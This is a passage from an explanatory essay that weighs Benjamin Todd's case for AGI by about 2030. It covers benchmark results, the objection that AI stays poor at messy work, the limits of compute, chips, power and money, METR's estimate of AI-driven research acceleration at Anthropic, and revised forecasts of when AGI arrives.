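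Another commenter argued that other benchmarks mostly reward memorised text, and preferred ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Ordinary people averaged 60%, while every model tested at the time scored below 5%. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which created the test, recorded 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The same model's score on the newer ARC-AGI-3 depended partly on the software used with it. It scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

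A materials physicist objected that the 80% gain Todd quoted from a study of an AI tool for finding new materials applied only to the top tenth of researchers, and that the tool was a specialised system, not a language model. Nobody in the discussion suspected the data at the time. MIT disowned the study on 16 May 2025, the date given in Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. According to The Decoder, MIT told the author to request the paper's withdrawal and, when the author did not, asked the preprint server to mark it as withdrawn.

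Todd used the study as an example of AI speeding up science, but has since removed it. Neither the benchmark trends nor the four drivers depended on the study.

### The case that AI stays poor at messy tasks

According to the objection Todd considers strongest, AI will become superhuman at clear, discrete tasks but might improve slowly or plateau at work such as managing a project for a year. Reinforcement learning needs a quick check of success and pretraining needs written examples, and such work provides neither. This objection predicts good benchmark results, so they do not answer it. If most knowledge jobs consist largely of messy tasks, people will remain the bottleneck. In its June 2025 newsletter, 80,000 Hours contrasted making an accurate diagnosis, which AI could already do, with guiding a patient through six months of treatment.

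Todd's example is a software engineer who spends half the working day coding. If AI makes the coding 10 times faster, a project that took 100 hours takes 55, with 5 hours of coding and 50 hours of everything else. Output rises by a factor of about 1.8, and it would only double even if coding were instant.

This arithmetic bears on premise 3. If coding were half of an AI research team's work, faster coding alone could never take the team past doubled productivity, Todd's threshold for a feedback loop. A modest speedup in the other half would take it past that threshold. If AI also made that work 1.5 times faster, the project would take about 38 hours and output would rise to 2.6 times its original level.

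Other critics have questioned whether benchmark results show that AI can do jobs, without responding directly to Todd's article. James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, wrote about an essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse and mentioned 80,000 Hours only as a source of similar views. He argued that psychologists check whether a test predicts performance on other tasks before they rely on it, and that AI researchers have rarely done the same for benchmarks.

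A separate 2025 post on the EA Forum argued against forecasts of near-term AGI in general and put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%. It argued that benchmarks cover only work that software can grade, and that developers have little incentive to create tests on which models keep scoring near zero. ARC-AGI-2 began as such a test, and models mastered it within 20 months. The point about grading is harder to dismiss because Todd includes it in his own account of what could go wrong.

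#### Todd's replies

Todd's main reply is that time horizons keep lengthening, and that longer tasks demand more context and more abstract thinking. But a task can be long without being messy. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people whose times it records also start each task without prior context, like new hires. Wiblin suggests that someone who already knew the software might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. METR has found that agents do worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

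METR's finding that performance on messier tasks, and in other fields, has improved at a similar rate from a lower starting point is better evidence for Todd. If that continues, AI will reach the same level in those areas, but later. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work suggested a gap of about 33 times at 80% success. Closing it would take five doublings, which is 20 months at the recent rate and about three years at the older one. The objection would then weaken the case for AGI by 2030 only if progress on messy tasks slows down or the gap is much larger.

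His other reply is that AI can split a long task into short ones, such as making a plan and then carrying out the first step. This works when the parts are independent, but METR does not count such work as long. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Someone still has to choose the next step in light of everything tried so far, which is often the messy part of the work.

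### Tests on realistic work

Some of the evidence from 2026 favours Todd. 80,000 Hours points to rapid progress on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic knowledge-work tasks, though it only partly tests messy work because each task comes with instructions and the necessary files. 80,000 Hours also quotes the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who said in January 2026 that AI reports turned to "garbage" after the first few sentences. In May he said that agents were doing in hours or days what people with master's degrees and PhDs in finance used to do over weeks or months. This is one executive's account, but it concerns work outside software.

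Running a business is a harder test because no one sets the tasks. Researchers have tried this in simulations such as Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a vending-machine business, and in a real shop and café, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin concluded in July 2026 that AI still struggled to run a business. He considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. These experiments cover few businesses, so they reveal weaknesses better than they measure how quickly those weaknesses are disappearing.

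In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a more systematic trial on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" do the jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They argue that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness because designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and companies sometimes train models to score well on the benchmarks.

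Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These are failures of judgement, which a model could make however well it coded.

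The scores are less discouraging. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, up from 65% for its predecessor a month earlier, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, only Claude improved at realistic work. Yet the two new models score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so models with similar index scores can differ by 17 points on realistic work. Epoch's work is mostly research and writing on a computer, and jobs that depend on managing people could be even harder for AI.

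Outside testers have reached similarly mixed verdicts. Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra a fully capable AI engineer after using it heavily before launch. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he found that it fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks, and he noted that his definition leaves out most jobs, where computer use is only one task among many.

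METR's latest tests include work that depends more on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Designing evaluations is a small part of AI research, and it requires the kind of judgement that AI would need to take over much more of that research.

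## Why the article expects AGI by about 2030 or a slowdown

Even if nobody knows when AGI will arrive, Todd thinks it is more likely to come in the next few years than in the 2040s. He expects the chance of discovering it to be highest while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest. In early 2025 the compute available for AI was tripling every year, because spending on AI chips was doubling and the chips were becoming about 1.6 times as efficient. The number of researchers was also rising quickly. If that growth slows around 2030, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year should fall too.

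Todd sketched a curve of these yearly chances but asked readers not to quote the numbers. To illustrate the logic with invented numbers, suppose each tenfold rise in effective compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI. If effective compute grows 12 times a year, it rises slightly more than tenfold annually, and the yearly chance is about 11%. If growth falls to 2.25 times a year, each tenfold rise takes almost three years, and the yearly chance drops to about 4%. Over a decade, the chance of AGI would be 68% at the faster rate and 31% at the slower one.

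The example assumes that each tenfold increase in compute is equally likely to produce AGI. If AGI requires only slightly more compute than companies will have in 2030, even slow growth will reach that level soon. If AGI depends on an idea that has little to do with compute, the date of the slowdown matters much less.

Todd writes that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, another advance as large as GPT-4's over GPT-3 would take more than 14 years, compared with 2.5 at the old pace. He doesn't make clear whether 50% is the combined growth rate or the rate for each. When both triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, or about 240-fold in 2.5 years. At a combined growth rate of 50%, a 240-fold gain takes 13.5 years, close to his figure. But if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by 50%, effective compute grows 2.25 times a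 year and the same gain takes about seven years, about half his figure but still a marked slowdown.

### The limits on money, power, chips and researchers

Todd expected companies to be able to afford the training runs of 2028. He saw much more difficulty in the next tenfold increase.

| Input | Around 2028 | The next tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $10 billion for the largest training run | Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and trillions for the step after that |
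| Electricity | AI chips use at least 4% of the US supply | At least 40% |
| Chips | The main manufacturer can comfortably make 5 times as many AI chips as in 2025 | 50 times as many, "a huge challenge" |
| Researchers | The workforce keeps doubling every one to three years | It must go on doubling until the supply of talented people runs out |

The date of about 2030 comes from the cost of training. Todd estimated that a cluster of chips costs about ten times as much as a training run on it. If spending on training grows 2.5 times a year, a run would cost $10 billion in 2028 and $100 billion by about mid-2030, when the cluster would cost around $1 trillion. By comparison, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet each made between $62 billion and $100 billion in profit in 2024. Todd thought that governments might pay for a trillion-dollar cluster if AI became a top military priority. Otherwise, AI would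 already have to be earning trillions of dollars, which would probably mean that AGI had arrived.

AI chip production cannot keep growing at its recent pace. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips, but in 2025 it still used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. AI companies could therefore get many more chips by taking over existing capacity. TSMC's total capacity was growing by only about 10% a year, so growth in AI chip production would slow sharply once AI chips took up most of that capacity. Training compute had also received a temporary boost. It grew fourfold a year while total compute grew threefold, because companies devoted a rising share of their chips to training.

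Todd's electricity figure is a rough estimate from chip sales. The research institute RAND projected about 8% of US supply for 2028, while other forecasters expected 3.5% to 5%. Todd also wrote that delays in moving data between chips could prevent a single training run ten times larger than the one he expected in 2028, though he thought engineers could probably work around some of the delays.

Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs a growing research workforce. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in 2025. Two more tenfold increases at that pace would take it to 300,000 by 2033. Todd expected the workforce to grow easily until the end of the decade, and its growth to slow in the early 2030s. A chip shortage would slow progress further, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

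### How the limits had changed by late 2026

Money has become a weaker constraint. Todd had worried that disappointing revenue might keep companies from paying for training runs above $10 billion, nearly halting progress after 2028. By October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, AI companies were earning over $100 billion a year, enough to pay for a run of that size. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic alone to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. He put the industry's capital spending for 2026 at about $600 billion, so the industry now spends in one year the "hundreds of billions" that Todd estimated for the next tenfold step. However, that spending is split among several companies, which also use the new data centres to serve customers. Wiblin calculates that AI would have to bring in about $600 billion a year for the investment to pay off.

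Chips have become scarcer. The price of a given amount of compute fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, but the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Wiblin explains that demand is growing even faster than supply, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. He argues that by 2030 AI will take such a huge share of chip and memory production that companies will no longer be able to expand by diverting production from phones, computers and games. Memory is already short. The market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and AI orders took up about half of available capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026.

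The data centres have also met resistance. Political Wire reported that US voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in November 2026. A data centre rejected by one town may just be built elsewhere, but finding a new site takes time, and Todd's fast scenario allows for little delay. His basic point about electricity also stands, since a tenfold rise from 4% would still require many new power plants.

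One limit has eased but the others remain, and 80,000 Hours still expects growth to slow around 2030. More money can help build chip factories and power plants faster, but they still take years. AI might ease the shortage of researchers by doing their work.

### Automating AI research

In Todd's account, AI has to earn enough to pay for each new round of training before the cost becomes prohibitive, and start contributing to research before companies run out of people to hire. He thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate because the work takes place entirely on computers, the people building the models know the field well, and nothing stops them from using the models on their own work. Agents would begin by writing code and helping researchers who were stuck. Later they might read the whole literature, generate thousands of ideas and test them in small experiments.

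Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which has Claude leading most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of rapid growth is a short record to extrapolate from, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, especially if they are messy.

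#### METR's estimate

An AI can lead a task without speeding up progress. The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining benchmark results, computing power and staffing at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025.

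This measurement uses Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, a version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9 times in METR's central estimate, and anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 times within the 95% confidence interval. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysing the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The 1.4 figure could mean that the index underestimated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

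Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had found none that would obviously stop the acceleration over the next year.

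The estimate changes the picture from July, when Wiblin thought progress had returned to its earlier rate after Mythos. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but that Anthropic's newer, unreleased models do not. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster progress, but said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

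#### Why experiments need compute

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double:

1. Better algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute. If the growth of training compute stays the same, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
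3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits. But Wiblin points out that people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cotra stresses that her result is very uncertain.

The same model gives reason to doubt that doubling research productivity, Todd's threshold for a feedback loop, would start one. Doubling labour would multiply the speed of algorithmic progress by the square root of two, an increase of about 40%. At Todd's growth rates, overall progress would speed up by just under 20%. That might be too little to offset the rising difficulty of new discoveries, let alone the slower growth of compute he expects around 2030.

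Wiblin gives reasons to expect diminishing returns. One AI researcher told him that shared software had cut some year-long PhD projects to an afternoon's work, yet the field's pace of progress had stayed roughly constant. Anthropic's research staff grew from tens to thousands without a comparable increase in speed. Wiblin thinks automating all the company's researchers might only double the pace of progress, because the AI researchers would all be waiting for the same chips. He also allows for a tenfold or twentyfold gain.

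In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) applies this argument to METR's estimate. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After allowing for that extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, part of the recent acceleration depends on the resource that Todd and Wiblin expect to become scarce.

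#### Two revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, treated METR's estimate as a major surprise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather give up all its human researchers than do without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

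Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use Anthropic's own data and METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecast. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

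Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that AGI was decades away, and Todd called him one of the best advocates of that view. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and that he now gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself until it surpasses any human expert) before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%.

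Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software can keep producing still better software on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that such a loop would yield, say, ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably take over the whole research process by 2027 or soon after, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data will then quickly disappear. METR's estimate supports the claim that AI already speeds up research, but it covers one year in which Anthropic's compute was growing, so it doesn't show how long a loop would last without more chips.

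### Whether there are only two outcomes

Todd calls his two scenarios a simplification and allows for futures in between. Growth in compute could slow gradually, or a war over Taiwan could delay AGI until the early 2030s. In February 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of a Chinese invasion before 2030 at 25%. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. AI companies could keep using chips already installed, but Todd thought new US factories would need a couple of years to restore supply. A severe recession or strict regulation could also cause a delay.

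AI might also speed up research just enough to make up for slower growth in compute. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, algorithms would have to improve eightfold a year instead of threefold to keep effective compute growing 12-fold. Progress would continue at its old pace beyond 2030. Todd groups this outcome with the fast scenario, but it would not necessarily produce AGI by about 2030.

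In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd described three scenarios instead of his earlier two: AGI by 2029, a slower path, and a plateau lasting decades. In the fastest scenario, each AI company could run the equivalent of about ten million researchers and perhaps make five years of progress in one year. Todd argued that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest timeline, since a new graduate and a senior official can have influence at different times.

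Todd's October probabilities make 2030 look less like a turning point. If his fast scenario covers the period to the end of 2029, its 40% probability is equivalent to about 15% a year. The 30% he gave the slower route is equivalent to about 11% a year from 2030 to 2035, if AGI has not already arrived. Erdil's figures fall more steeply, from about 10% a year before 2029 to about 4% a year until 2040, if the intelligence explosion and full automation are roughly the same event. Erdil's forecast therefore fits Todd's 2025 argument for AGI by about 2030 or a slowdown better than Todd's own revised numbers do.

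A deliberate pause fits neither of the original scenarios, because companies would stop by choice while they still had the means to continue. Todd, in his October figures, and the AI Futures Project, in its forecast, both assume there will be no such pause. But support for one has grown. Wiblin notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis all want the world to develop the means for a coordinated pause, and that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to manage the pace of development. Todd told Qureshi that companies were unlikely to stop voluntarily, so a pause before the feedback loop takes hold would need broad political support.
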